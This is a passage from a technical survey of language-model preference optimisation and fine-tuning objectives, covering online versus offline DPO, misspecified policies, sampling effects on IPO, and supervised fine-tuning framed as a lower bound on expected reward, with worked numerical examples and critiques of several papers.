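Swamy and colleagues find this gap puzzling because DPO and RLHF share an optimum in theory. They prove that the optimum is shared however few responses the data cover, provided the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and the policy can represent the solutions. The first condition is plausible because reward models usually start from the same network as the policy. A reward model also cannot add information about what people want beyond what is in the preference data and the starting model.

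They consider six explanations for the gap. The simplest is that fresh samples are informative in themselves. They object that the reward model's labels for these samples only repeat what it learned from the old data. Another explanation is that DPO cannot enforce its KL penalty on responses outside the data. They accept that this contributes, but note that in other work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO has not closed the gap, and that methods without a reference policy can do well.

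Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. These small gains seem to count against the idea that the extra samples make optimisation easier even if they are redundant, because adding more should then help further.

Reward models may also benefit more than policies do from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human dataset with pairs from the fine-tuned model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then reached 56.8%, and a round of online DPO after it reached 65.2%, so a gap remained. But online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model reached only 58.8%, which was two points above offline DPO, down from 6.4 points in the main experiment. The researchers expected this smaller gap, since both methods now learned from the fine-tuned model's own responses. It also suggests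 that much of the original gap came from who had written the pairs.

The experiments could not rule out the idea that reward models generalise better to new responses. On held-out human preferences, the smaller reward model gave the correct label an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the implicit reward of the DPO policy. Reward models were also better at picking the best of many new samples. These results do not explain why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

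They prefer to explain this by a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model quickly learns a simple rule for judging summaries. Reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies. DPO searches all policies, so it needs more data to find an equally good one.

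Several results fit this account. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected among the samples of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. The account also predicts that online training loses its advantage when writing is no harder than checking. For two-word summaries, online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward was the overlap with a hidden human summary. A model would have to know that summary to check well, and if it knew the summary, it could copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this test and offline DPO scored 0.354.

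These tests are inconclusive because other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. And a reward model that has to predict a hidden text will perform poorly, which would make online training useless whatever the reason for its usual advantage. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against their own hypothesis. That hypothesis implies a larger advantage for online training on long tasks with many steps, which their experiments on short summaries could not test.

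### When the policy cannot fit every preference

A real policy may be unable to represent the optimum. Its end point then depends on which pairs are in the data, even with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL( p ‖ σ(βh) )

where n(y, y′) is the number of times the pair occurs, p is the true preference probability, and the divergence is between the two possible labels. If the policy can match every p, all the terms are zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the policy has to compromise, and it fits the most frequent pairs best.

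Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. A single parameter θ sets their probabilities, which are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1 respectively. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of 1/3 and the average reward is 1. Raising the probability of response 2, the best one, requires a negative θ. A negative θ also makes response 1 less probable than response 3, although people prefer response 1 to response 3.

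Suppose the data compare responses 1 and 2 five times, 2 and 3 five times, and 1 and 3 fifty times, with every label drawn from the correct preferences. At θ = 0 and β = 1, each pair's push on θ is the product of its count, the error in the predicted preference, and the change in h per unit of θ. The pushes are −2.3, −1.9 and +11.6, so θ increases. DPO stops at θ = 0.40, where the probabilities are (0.47, 0.21, 0.32). Response 2, the best, has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 0.895, below that of the untrained policy.

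The next table compares this result with other ways of training the same policy:

| Training | θ | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.895 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, pairs from the current policy | −0.87 | 1.36 | 1.152 |
| Exact maximum of J | −1.00 | 1.42 | 1.154 |

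With pairs sampled from the current policy, following the ordinary DPO gradient brings θ very close to the maximum of J, because the comparisons that pulled θ the wrong way become rarer as response 3 does. This is a reason to use fresh pairs regardless of how well the reward model generalises. Shi, Song and colleagues earlier constructed a case where DPO leaves a restricted policy exactly where it started, but in this example DPO without fresh pairs makes the policy worse.

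AuxDPO is the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose. It adds a trainable offset δ(y) to each implicit reward inside the loss, to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. The offsets must satisfy

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) δ(y) s(y) = 0

with the score functions taken at the reference policy. A reward equal to δ would then have zero policy gradient there. In the example, this forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset. With θ = −0.5, the implicit rewards differ from (−0.5, 0.5, 0) only by a constant, and an offset of 1.5 for the first two responses turns these into (1, 2, 0). All three preferences now fit exactly, so the counts no longer matter. The method is accurate when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. At β = 1 it stops well short of the maximum of J.

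Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains are large, but it is unclear whether they come from the mechanism in the theory. The implementation enforces the constraint batch by batch, and in a model with billions of parameters, the score functions of the few responses in a batch will almost always be linearly independent. Only offsets of zero then satisfy the constraint, so the implementation uses a soft penalty and a second term that keeps the offsets away from zero. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the processors.

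### A reference policy that prefers the rejected response

Pairs from other models raise a further problem, because the reference policy may consider the chosen response much less likely than the rejected one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if, for every pair,

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]/β

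This is exactly the condition under which the optimal policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. In the running example, the left-hand side is −0.693 for A and B. At β = 0.5 the right-hand side is −2, so the condition holds. At β = 2 the right-hand side is −0.5, so the condition fails. The optimal policy is then (0.292, 0.354, 0.354), which still gives the wrong answer B a higher probability than A.

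The condition is useful, but it does not distinguish DPO from RLHF. At that policy, βh for A over B equals the true reward gap of 1, so the average DPO gradient is zero there too. The derivation of DPO depends only on the reward gap and does not assume that the optimal policy ranks the two responses as people do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also ends at a policy that prefers the rejected response, and describe this as the best trade-off between reward and penalty. When β is large, neither method can be expected to reverse a strong preference of the reference policy.

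They also describe a region where the DPO loss has fallen but the policy still prefers the rejected response, and argue that weak gradients can trap training there. The factor σ(−βh) starts at ½ however strongly the reference favours the rejected response. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.27 after the policy has closed a gap of 10 in log-probability, so training slows down but does not stop.

As a remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO) replaces βh in the DPO loss with βh − m, where m is a positive margin. Training then has to separate the two responses further before the pair's weight in the gradient falls. The margin is proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x), which is extremely large for a long response, so it needs a tiny multiplier or some rescaling. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 28.9% with DPO to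 32.6%. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.1% to 26.6%.

### Sampling when preferences do not fit one reward

The choice of pairs can matter even for a policy with no restrictions. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from IPO's optimum, which favours responses that people are likely to prefer to a response from the data, and so depends on where the data's responses came from. DPO's optimum can also depend on this, but only when the Bradley–Terry model fails to hold.

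Suppose people prefer response 1 to both response 2 and response 3 by 55% to 45%, and prefer 2 to 3 by 95% to 5%. Response 1 ought to come first because it beats both of the others. If 80% of the data are response 3 and the rest is split equally between the other two, P is 0.545 for response 1 and 0.855 for response 2, so IPO with a uniform reference ranks response 2 first. If 80% are response 2 instead, the values are 0.545 and 0.540, so it ranks response 1 first. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution works for every set of preferences, but that whenever one response beats all others, some distribution puts it first. The distributions in their proof sample better responses more often, as a well-trained model would.

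IPO also separates good responses more strongly when the data are sampled from a good model. If responses 1, 2 and 3 have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1, 2 and 0, responses 1 and 2 differ in P by 0.150 when the data contain only response 3, and by 0.231 when they contain only response 1 or only response 2. Almost any response beats a bad one, so comparisons with bad responses show little about which of two good responses is better.

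The effect can build up when developers repeat the process. In the model that Chen and colleagues analyse, each round's data contain a share λ of responses from the current policy, and the new reference is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy, with weight α, and the original reference. If preferences run in a circle, with each response beating the next with probability ½ + a, the policy oscillates whenever

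α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

With a = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the left-hand side is 1.58 if all the data are fresh, and the policy never settles. If half the data come from a fixed source, the left-hand side is 0.58, and a policy that starts near the balanced solution returns to it. When preferences rank the responses consistently, the policy can instead collapse to always giving the top-ranked response. This happens with α = 1, as it does under REBEL's moving reference. A smaller α prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close to it if β is small.

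Chen and colleagues checked this on preferences from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, using groups of four responses to the same prompt. Larger values of α and λ/β led to stronger oscillation in the 118 groups with circular preferences, and to less varied policies in the 4,924 groups with a clear order. They applied the exact update to tables of preferences rather than training a language model. They compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or coherence, which produces some of the circular preferences. A similar analysis of DPO gave the same qualitative results.

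## Log-likelihood losses as lower bounds on expected reward

Many developers train on old responses without using pairs or importance weights. They keep the good responses and fine-tune the model to make them more probable. This maximises a lower bound on expected reward, and changing one weight in the bound turns its gradient into the exact policy gradient.

### Removing the ratio

Let u be the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the behaviour policy, π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x). Importance sampling gives

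E[r] = the average of u r(x, y) over responses y drawn from μ

For every positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, and the two sides are equal only at u = 1. If no reward is negative, putting 1 + log u in place of u can only lower the average:

E[r] ≥ the average of (1 + log u) r(x, y) over responses y drawn from μ

The gradient of log u is the score function s(y), so the gradient of the bound is the average of r(x, y) s(y) over the data. This is the off-policy policy gradient without the ratio. The argument fails for negative rewards, which matters for rejected responses.

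If good responses earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, only the good responses contribute to the bound, so maximising it means maximising their log-likelihood. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, set out this argument for language models and credit the bound to older work on reward-weighted regression. They assume that μ can produce every response that π_θ can, but the bound holds even if it can't. In that case, the average over μ omits the rewards of the responses that μ cannot produce. Those rewards are never negative, so the average still cannot exceed the expected reward.

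Suppose the reference policy generated the data in the running example. Response A, the only correct one, has probability 0.2 under the reference policy and 0.4 under the current policy, so its ratio is 2. Expected reward is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the bound is 0.2 × (1 + log 2) = 0.339. The gradient of the bound is (0.12, −0.04, −0.08), which is half the policy gradient.

If the starting model generated the data, every ratio starts at 1 and the bound initially equals expected reward. Any later policy whose bound is above this value must then have a higher expected reward than the starting model. This guarantee does not hold when the responses came from people or a stronger model, because the bound then starts below expected reward and can rise while expected reward falls.

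Even with the guarantee, fine-tuning on good responses may not reach the best policy. Qin and Springenberg show this with a two-armed bandit in which the left arm succeeds half the time and the right arm always does. The reference policy chooses each arm equally often, so its successes include two right pulls for every left pull. A policy fine-tuned on these successes matches that ratio, so it chooses the right arm two thirds of the time. Expected reward rises from 0.75 to 0.833, but always choosing the right arm would earn 1.

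*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same limit for language models. Without negative examples, the policy stays close to the data, so improving it further requires new responses. In the bandit, two more rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning would raise the right arm's share to 8/9. Fine-tuning on the filtered samples is the same rule as AsymRE with a baseline of zero.

### Putting the ratio back as a weight

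The inequality also holds for u/w, where w is any positive number. Multiplying by w gives

u ≥ w(1 + log(u/w))

On a graph of u against log u, the left-hand side is an exponential curve and the right-hand side is its tangent at u = w. The plain bound is the tangent at u = 1. With w held fixed during differentiation, the gradient of the weighted bound is the average of w r(x, y) s(y). When w = u, the tangent touches the curve at the current policy, so the bound equals expected reward and its gradient is the exact policy gradient.

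The table shows the bounds in the running example as A becomes more probable. The last column uses the ratio as the weight, capped at 1.8.

| A's ratio | Expected reward | Plain bound | Weight fixed at 1.8 | Weight clipped at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.477 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

A fixed weight of 1.8 makes the bound looser until A's ratio passes about 1.38. A weight that follows the ratio avoids this, but it brings back the variance of importance sampling, which is severe for long responses. Clipping the weight limits the variance and keeps the bound valid, because the bound holds for any positive w. By contrast, clipping the weights in an ordinary importance-sampling estimate biases it.

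### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg turn the weighted bound into a training method, importance-weighted fine-tuning. The weight is q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training, so it follows the true ratio with a delay. In the bandit, different weights lead to these policies:

| Training on the successes | Share of right arm | Expected reward |
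|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Weights clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.947 | 0.974 |
| Exact weights | 1 | 1 |

The weights add information from the reference probabilities, though Qin and Springenberg describe it as information recovered from the discarded failures. The reference tried both arms equally often, and the right arm appears twice as often among the successes, so it must succeed twice as often. With exact weights the policy also loses all variety, which is harmless here. Clipping preserves a little variety but slightly lowers the reward.

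They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult problems. They clipped the terms for individual tokens at 0.2 and 1.8 and divided them by ten before combining them into a weight for the response. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The plain fine-tuning results come from the dataset's developers, and "forced thinking" means that the model was made to continue whenever it would have stopped early.

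| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning, forced thinking | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Weights for single tokens | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| Weights for whole responses | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The weighted model did well without forced thinking, but the gain on AIME amounts to three more problems out of 30.

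The experiment also departs from the theory in its choice of reference model. Qin and Springenberg attribute the solutions to Google's Gemini Flash, whose probabilities they could not compute, so they used the starting Qwen model as the reference. All weights therefore began at 1, although the true ratio between Qwen's and Gemini's probabilities could have been far from 1. The bound still holds with these weights, but it starts out loose and does not become tight even when q matches the policy. The results therefore support the weighting rule more than the explanation that it works by tightening the bound.

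Qin and Springenberg also tested simulated robots, where every recorded attempt has a numerical score. They sampled higher-scoring attempts more often for training, then added importance weights. On a kitchen task, success rose from 45.6 with plain fine-tuning to 58.2 with this sampling and 61.8 with both changes. On standard locomotion tasks, the weights made little difference except for one walking robot, whose score rose from 66.2 to 75.8. Qin and Springenberg describe sampling by quality as another way to tighten the bound, but a graded score is a different reward from pass or fail, so the two bounds apply to different objectives.

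### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a single demonstration y*, which is its score function s(y*). They rewrite it as an average over the model's own responses:

s(y*) = the average of (1/π_θ(y|x)) 𝟙[y = y*] s(y) over responses y drawn from π_θ

The indicator 𝟙[y = y*] is 1 if the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. In this form, fine-tuning is a policy gradient with a very sparse reward and an extra weight of 1/π_θ. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that this weight makes the gradients too large when the demonstration is improbable. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and also concludes that the variance is high.

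The identity is correct, but it does not imply that gradients become large when the demonstration is improbable, because the weight 1/π_θ exactly offsets how rarely the model would produce it. The variance would be enormous if y* had to be sampled from the model, but SFT takes y* from the dataset. For a single softmax choice, the score function with respect to the logits has norm at most √2, however small the probability. The same cancellation keeps DPO's updates finite for improbable rejected responses.

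Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) removes the extra weight by multiplying the log-likelihood by π_θ(y*|x), which is held fixed during differentiation. Because π_θ ∇log π_θ = ∇π_θ, DFT follows the gradient of the demonstration's probability. This is the exact policy gradient if the demonstration is the only response that earns a reward, as A is in the running example.

The exact gradient of expected reward is nearly zero when a demonstration is improbable, whereas log-likelihood is steepest there. If a prompt has only two possible responses and the demonstration starts at a probability of 0.1%, plain fine-tuning with a learning rate of 1 raises that probability to 50% in about four steps, but DFT needs about 500. A loss that follows expected reward more closely can therefore be harder to train, even without sampling noise.

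Long responses make this version of DFT unusable. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.7, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. Wu, Zhou and colleagues therefore give each token its own probability as a weight. They compared the options by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 mathematics solutions and averaging its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Weight | Average accuracy |
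|---|---|
| No training | 15.9% |
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 18.0% |
| Probability of the whole response | 15.8% |
| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 17.2% |
| Probability of each token | 31.6% |

The model learned nothing from the version that follows the exact policy gradient. The successful version maximises the sum of the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens, each predicted from the demonstrated tokens before it. This sum is not the expected reward of a whole response, so the policy-gradient derivation does not explain why this version works.

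A more direct explanation is that the token weights change which tokens the model learns from. The gradient on a training token's own logit has size 1 − p in plain fine-tuning, where p is the token's probability, and p(1 − p) in DFT. At p = 0.01 these are 0.99 and 0.0099; at p = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.09. With DFT, the model therefore learns almost nothing from tokens it gives a low probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that DFT raised the probability of some training tokens and lowered that of others, and that the least likely ones were often punctuation and connecting words. They compare this to learning from noisy demonstrations, where ignoring examples that are hard to fit can help.

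DFT beat plain fine-tuning for all five models trained on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with plain fine-tuning and to 37.2% with DFT. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with plain fine-tuning and to 11.0% with DFT. Better data helped plain fine-tuning much more. When trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the smaller Qwen model reached 29.2% with plain fine-tuning and 38.2% with DFT.

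DFT did harm when the task was to learn facts. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. This is expected, because a model that does not know a fact gives the correct answer a low probability, and DFT therefore gives that answer little weight in training.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the starting model generated the training data, as the lower bound's guarantee requires. They had the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generate four answers to each of 100,000 questions and trained on the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Plain fine-tuning reached 24.0%, DPO on pairs from the same answers 23.2%, GRPO with fresh answers 32.0% and DFT 35.4%. DFT's result is strong for a method that uses neither rejected responses nor fresh data, but the experiment covers only one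 small model and one configuration of GRPO.

DFT weights a response by its probability, whereas importance sampling divides that probability by the behaviour policy's. The difference matters when a prompt has several good responses. Suppose the reference in the two-armed bandit chose the left arm 80% of the time. Its successes would then include two left pulls for every right pull. Exact importance weights would still lead to the right arm. DFT would maximise the average probability of the recorded successes and so learn to always choose the left arm, with an expected reward of 0.5. This is lower than the 0.667 from plain fine-tuning and the 0.6 from the reference policy.

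*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also interprets fine-tuning as a policy gradient but weights demonstrations in the opposite way. It treats the missing baseline as the flaw and subtracts the model's current success probability from the reward of 1. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a demonstration has a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.01 in the whole-response version of DFT. The policy-gradient interpretation therefore doesn't determine which demonstrations should count most.

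### Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning

Because DFT favours tokens that are already likely, its preferences reinforce themselves. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that on medical questions a model trained with DFT moved far from its starting point. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the DFT loss:

λ KL(π_base ‖ π_θ)

Here π_base is the frozen starting model, and λ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The divergence is in the opposite direction to the one in J. It averages over the starting model's responses, so it mainly discourages the policy from assigning low probability to responses that are likely under the starting model. The direction used in J worked less well in the paper's tests.

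They trained Llama 2 7B on medical exam questions and averaged its accuracy over three multiple-choice tests. It scored 31.4% before training.

| Training samples | Plain fine-tuning | DFT | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| 30,000 | 36.0% | 33.1% | 42.0% |
| 100,000 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 40.0% |

At 10,000 samples, DFT lowered accuracy by 2.19 points, while the anchored version raised it by 10.65. The penalty alone does not explain the gain, because adding it to plain fine-tuning gave only 31.0%. DFT improved with more data and overtook plain fine-tuning at 100,000 samples, so it does not always fail on factual material.

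These scores are uncertain by several points. In another comparison in the same paper, also with 10,000 samples, DFT scores 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Importance-weighted fine-tuning scores 33.0% in one table and 36.3% in another.

On mathematics, where DFT was already strong, anchoring added less. Qwen2.5-7B reached about 27% with DFT at both 10,000 and 100,000 samples, and 28.8% and 30.5% with the anchored version. In some of the medical experiments, anchoring mainly kept scores from falling. Qwen2.5-7B started at 65.3% and fell to 60.0% with plain fine-tuning and 45.7% with DFT, but stayed at 65.9% with anchoring. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 72.9% to 33.8% with plain fine-tuning. A drop that large suggests that the training settings were poorly suited to some of the models, which makes the comparison with plain fine-tuning less informative.

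Keeping a second model for the penalty raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and lengthened training by about a quarter. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5% on the medical tests.

### When constants go missing

Zhu, Su and colleagues also claim to prove that DFT maximises a strictly tighter bound than plain fine-tuning whenever the policy gives different probabilities to different good responses. The proof compares the two bounds after dropping every term that does not depend on θ. These terms do not affect the gradient when training with a given weight w, but they depend on w, so they cannot be left out when comparing bounds with different weights.

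In the running example at ratio 2, the full bounds are 0.339 with a weight of 1 and 0.398 with a weight of 1.8. Without the constants they become 0.2 log 0.4 = −0.183 and 0.36 log 0.4 = −0.330, so the tighter bound looks looser. The claim that fine-tuning maximises a lower bound is also trivial without the constants, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and the expected reward here is never negative. Qin and Springenberg's statement that their objective approaches expected reward as q approaches the policy is true only with the constants included.

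The theorem fails at the start of training if the starting model generated the data, because the plain bound then equals expected reward and no bound can be strictly tighter. For example, suppose there are two good responses, A and B, with different probabilities. The proof uses weights proportional to each response's current probability, scaled to average 1 over the good data.

| | Policy (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | Policy (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
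|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Plain bound | 0.600 | 0.461 |
| Bound with DFT weights | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Plain bound, constants dropped | −0.688 | −0.827 |
| DFT weights, constants dropped | −0.633 | −0.758 |

The DFT bound is looser at the first policy, which is the reference, and tighter after the policy has moved to the second set of probabilities. Without the constants, the comparison favours DFT in both cases.

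Zhu, Su and colleagues also use final accuracy as a proxy for tightness. They argue that the medical scores of plain fine-tuning (33.4%), the anchored version (42.0%) and DAPO, a variant of GRPO (42.3%), support the theory. But by the same measure DFT (26.0%) would have the loosest bound, which contradicts the theorem. Nor can the anchored version's penalty have helped by tightening the bound, because subtracting a non-negative quantity from a lower bound cannot make it tighter. The anchored loss scored higher than DFT on the medical tests because it kept the model from drifting.

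### Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limit drift by applying PPO's objective to demonstrations. They give every demonstrated token an advantage of 1 and maximise the average of min(ρ, 1 + ε), where ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a recent copy of the model.

This is also a lower bound when rewards are non-negative and the recent copy generated the data. In the running example, with one-token responses from the reference policy and ε = 0.28, the bound equals expected reward until A's ratio reaches 1.28. It then stays at 0.256, which at ratio 2 is below the plain bound of 0.339. Clipping the ratio removes the gradient beyond the limit, whereas clipping the weight in importance-weighted fine-tuning does not, so the recent copy has to be updated regularly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct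 reached 13.0% on AIME 2024 with a copy that never changed, compared with 19.4% when the copy was updated every eight steps.

In practice, other models or people usually write the demonstrations, so the ratio does not correct for sampling. Zhu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the ratio mainly as a regulariser. They trained on long mathematical solutions and measured abilities that the data did not cover. For Llama 3.1 8B, plain fine-tuning raised the average on mathematics from 20.1% to 36.8% but lowered the average on seven other benchmarks from 52.7% to 50.5%. The proximal version reached 35.9% on mathematics and raised the average on the other seven to 59.3%.

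The proximal version also gave DPO a better starting point. After fine-tuning on the chosen responses of a preference dataset, Qwen3-4B won 11.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard with the proximal version and 17.9% with the plain version. After DPO, it won 36.4% with the proximal version and 26.5% with the plain version. Zhu, Xie and colleagues suggest that plain fine-tuning had made the model so certain of the chosen responses that it could learn little from the preference pairs.

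They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using two mathematics tests, TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 8.8 | 66.1 | 73.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 22.1 | 23.0 | 63.1 | 54.4 |
| Plain, a quarter of the learning rate | 21.3 | 22.5 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
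| Importance-weighted | 17.6 | 20.3 | 63.7 | 43.9 |
| DFT | 10.7 | 10.1 | 54.5 | 47.3 |
| Proximal | 19.4 | 22.0 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| Proximal, three times the learning rate | 22.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 71.3 |

DFT did not improve mathematics performance here, although Wu, Zhou and colleagues found large gains when they trained a smaller model, already specialised in mathematics, on similar data. Importance-weighted fine-tuning did worse than plain fine-tuning, whereas Qin and Springenberg found the opposite. The version tested here used a ratio for each token rather than for the whole response, so it does not directly test their preferred method.

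Lowering the learning rate of plain fine-tuning recovered about three quarters of the drop in its IFEval score and barely reduced its scores on the mathematics tests. Much of the proximal version's advantage over plain fine-tuning therefore seems to come from taking smaller steps. The proximal version, at the higher of its two learning rates, still did slightly better on all four tests than plain fine-tuning with the lowered rate.

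## Rejected responses, where the lower bound fails

The lower bound in the previous section holds only if no reward is negative. It can therefore fail when rejected responses get negative rewards, as when REINFORCE is used with a reward of +1 for the chosen response in a pair and −1 for the rejected one.

### The inequality reverses

Let u again be a response's probability ratio to the behaviour policy. Since u ≥ 1 + log u, multiplying by a negative reward gives

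u r ≤ (1 + log u) r when r < 0

For rejected responses, the logarithm gives an upper bound. If the reward is −1, a response's true contribution is −u, which rises towards 0 as the policy stops producing that response. The log surrogate, −(1 + log u), instead rises without limit. At u = 0.01, the true contribution is −0.01 and the surrogate is 3.6.

The gradients differ in the same way. The true gradient multiplies the score function by −u, so it shrinks as the response becomes improbable, while the surrogate gradient multiplies it by −1 at any probability. On-policy training avoids this problem because improbable responses rarely appear in fresh samples, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains, but a fixed dataset keeps supplying them.

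Suppose the wrong answers B and C in the running example have a reward of −1 instead of 0, and the reference policy generated the data. At the current policy, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the expected reward is −0.2 and the surrogate is −0.184. If nearly all of B's probability moves to C, giving (0.4, 0.002, 0.598), the expected reward is still −0.2 because C is just as wrong, but the surrogate rises to 1.497, which is above the maximum possible expected reward of 1.

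When a dataset contains both good and bad responses, the surrogate adds a lower bound for the good ones to an upper bound for the bad ones, so the sum can be above or below the expected reward. For example, at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) the sum is 0.174, slightly below the true value of 0.2. A preference loss therefore can't simply be read as a lower bound on expected reward. DPO's objective at least can't increase without limit, because log σ(βh) never exceeds 0.

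### The factor on a rejected response

The next table compares how strongly each method pushes a rejected response down. The behaviour and reference policies are the same, so each response has only one ratio, which is 2 for the chosen response. The DPO columns omit the overall multiplier β.

| Rejected ratio | True policy gradient | Log surrogate | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
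| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.066 | 0.37 |

As the ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the factor in the true gradient falls to a fiftieth of its initial value. DPO's factor falls to a fifth of its initial value with β = 0.5 and to 80% with β = 0.1, because DPO raises the ratio to the power β. At common values of β, DPO is therefore closer to the log surrogate than to the policy gradient in how it treats rejected responses.

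### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a large enough constant makes every reward non-negative and restores the lower bound. But off-policy, the constant changes the average update, as a baseline does. In the example, where the data come from the reference policy, adding 1 to every reward changes the step by (−0.2, 0.2, 0), which works against the correct answer A. Like the lowered baseline in Asymmetric REINFORCE, the constant pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy. With rewards of +1 and −1, adding 1 also gives the wrong answers a reward of zero, so they drop out of the loss.

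Le Roux (2016) points out in *Efficient iterative policy optimization* that a single very bad outcome can slow all learning, because a large constant must be added to make every reward non-negative. Suppose A earns 1, B earns 0 and C earns −10. Adding 10 gives rewards of (11, 10, 0), and maximising the bound leads to a policy of (0.355, 0.645, 0). If C had earned 0, no constant would have been needed and the policy would have learned to always answer A.

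Le Roux's remedy is a different bound for negative rewards. If log π_θ is a concave function of the parameters, it lies below its tangent at the behaviour policy, so

u ≤ exp[(θ − θ₀) · s₀(y)]

where θ₀ and s₀ are the behaviour policy's parameters and score function. For B in the example, the right-hand side is 0.574 and the true ratio is 0.5. A reward of −1 then contributes −0.574, which is a valid lower bound. A softmax with one parameter per response has the necessary concavity, but a neural network generally does not.

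Experiments confirm that adding a constant to the rewards matters. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with three reward schemes. On fixed data, training was stable only with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. On fresh responses from a copy of the model with slightly altered weights, those rewards were the least stable, and rewards centred on the group mean were the most stable.

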